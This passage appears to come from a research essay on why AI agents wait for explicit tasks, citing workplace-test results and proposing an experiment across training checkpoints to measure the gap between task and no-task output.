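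The user may need the agent to wait. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, point out that even correct unrequested work can be unsuited to the situation, take time to review and damage trust. Kozachek and Srivastava report that their own university used the workplace test to choose a model for advising applicants. The university picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of the model's files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

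An agent could also take the smaller step of telling somebody what it had found. Agents in the workplaces often noticed a real problem while thinking but had nobody to report it to. A message such as "Three reviews are overdue. Should I prepare them?" would show useful initiative without the risk of changing the records.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows where the habit of waiting comes from. To find out, researchers could run the same workplace test on successive checkpoints of one open model. Olmo 3 7B would suit this because its public checkpoints cover every training stage. Apertus 1.5 8B would be an interesting second choice because the earlier Apertus model was so active.

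The quantity to measure at each checkpoint is the difference that a task makes:

G = P(produces something | explicit task) − P(produces something | no task)

For the ten models in the workplaces, G was about 67 percentage points (86.0 − 18.7). If G first becomes large after supervised fine-tuning, the model probably learned to wait from example conversations in which every reply follows a request. If G jumps during reinforcement learning, that would suggest the model learned to wait from environments that always supply a task. If G is already large in the base model, the habit comes from pre-training or mid-training.

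The agents would need an extra tool for messaging a user, and the researchers would have to count those messages separately from completed work. If the base model couldn't use the tools, its low production rate wouldn't be evidence of its disposition, and the researchers would have to start the comparison from the first checkpoint that could use them.

Running each of four checkpoints 240 times would cost about $48 at the roughly $0.05 per run that Kozachek and Srivastava paid, though researchers would probably have to host the checkpoints themselves. If 180 of each checkpoint's runs were open-ended and 60 explicit, and the rates were similar to those in the study, researchers could detect a change in G of about 15 points. Detecting smaller changes would require more runs, particularly with the explicit task.
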